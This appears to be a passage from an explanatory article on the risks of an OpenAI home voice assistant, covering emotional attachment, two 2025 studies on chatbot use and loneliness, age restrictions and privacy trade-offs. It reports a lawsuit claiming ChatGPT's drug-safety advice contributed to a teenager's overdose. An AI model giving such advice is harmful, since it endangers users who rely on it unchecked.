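Brockman told Stern that small acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" help people and machines exchange information quickly, according to Video Highlight. The same sounds make people feel that someone is listening. A voice assistant that remembers its owner's troubles and is available at any hour, for as long as the owner wants to talk, could easily become a companion, whether or not OpenAI designs it as one. The speaker's reported movements would strengthen the effect.

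The best controlled evidence on voice is in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with ChatGPT speaking in a neutral or more engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

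At first, people who talked to ChatGPT seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. This advantage shrank among people who used it a lot, especially with the neutral voice, so a more expressive voice was not clearly more harmful. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with other people.

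The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it. Lonely people may have talked to it more, so the study does not show that heavy use made anyone lonely. The study also lasted only four weeks, while somebody could own a speaker for years, and it used the older voice mode, which is less natural than GPT-Live.

However, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found in a series of experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use. The two studies can both be right if a conversation helps that day but heavy use gradually displaces friends. Nobody has yet followed voice assistant users for long enough to find out.

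Trusting a chatbot's advice too much can also be dangerous. According to MacRumors, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit in May 2026 that blamed ChatGPT for the overdose of a teenager who had asked it whether the drugs were safe to take. The lawsuit concerns advice rather than attachment, but someone who is attached to an assistant may be less likely to check its advice with anyone else.

Some protections already exist. According to OpenAI's help centre, ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies extra restrictions if so, and users can adjust how warm and enthusiastic it sounds. Parents can receive safety notifications (OpenAI, 2025). Dots are for adults only.

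These protections assume that each account has one user. A kitchen speaker would be linked to a parent's account but used by the whole family, so it would have to recognise when a child was speaking to apply a child's restrictions. To do that reliably, it would probably need to analyse the child's voice or face, and a cautious parent would not want it to collect that information.

Stronger privacy can also make it harder to protect someone in danger. If a conversation can be read only inside a sealed server, OpenAI cannot warn a parent about it unless software on that server sends an alert. Private Safety Processing is designed to send limited alerts of this kind for businesses. A family version would have to determine when a teenager's private conversation justified telling a parent, and either a needless alert or a missed one could do serious harm.
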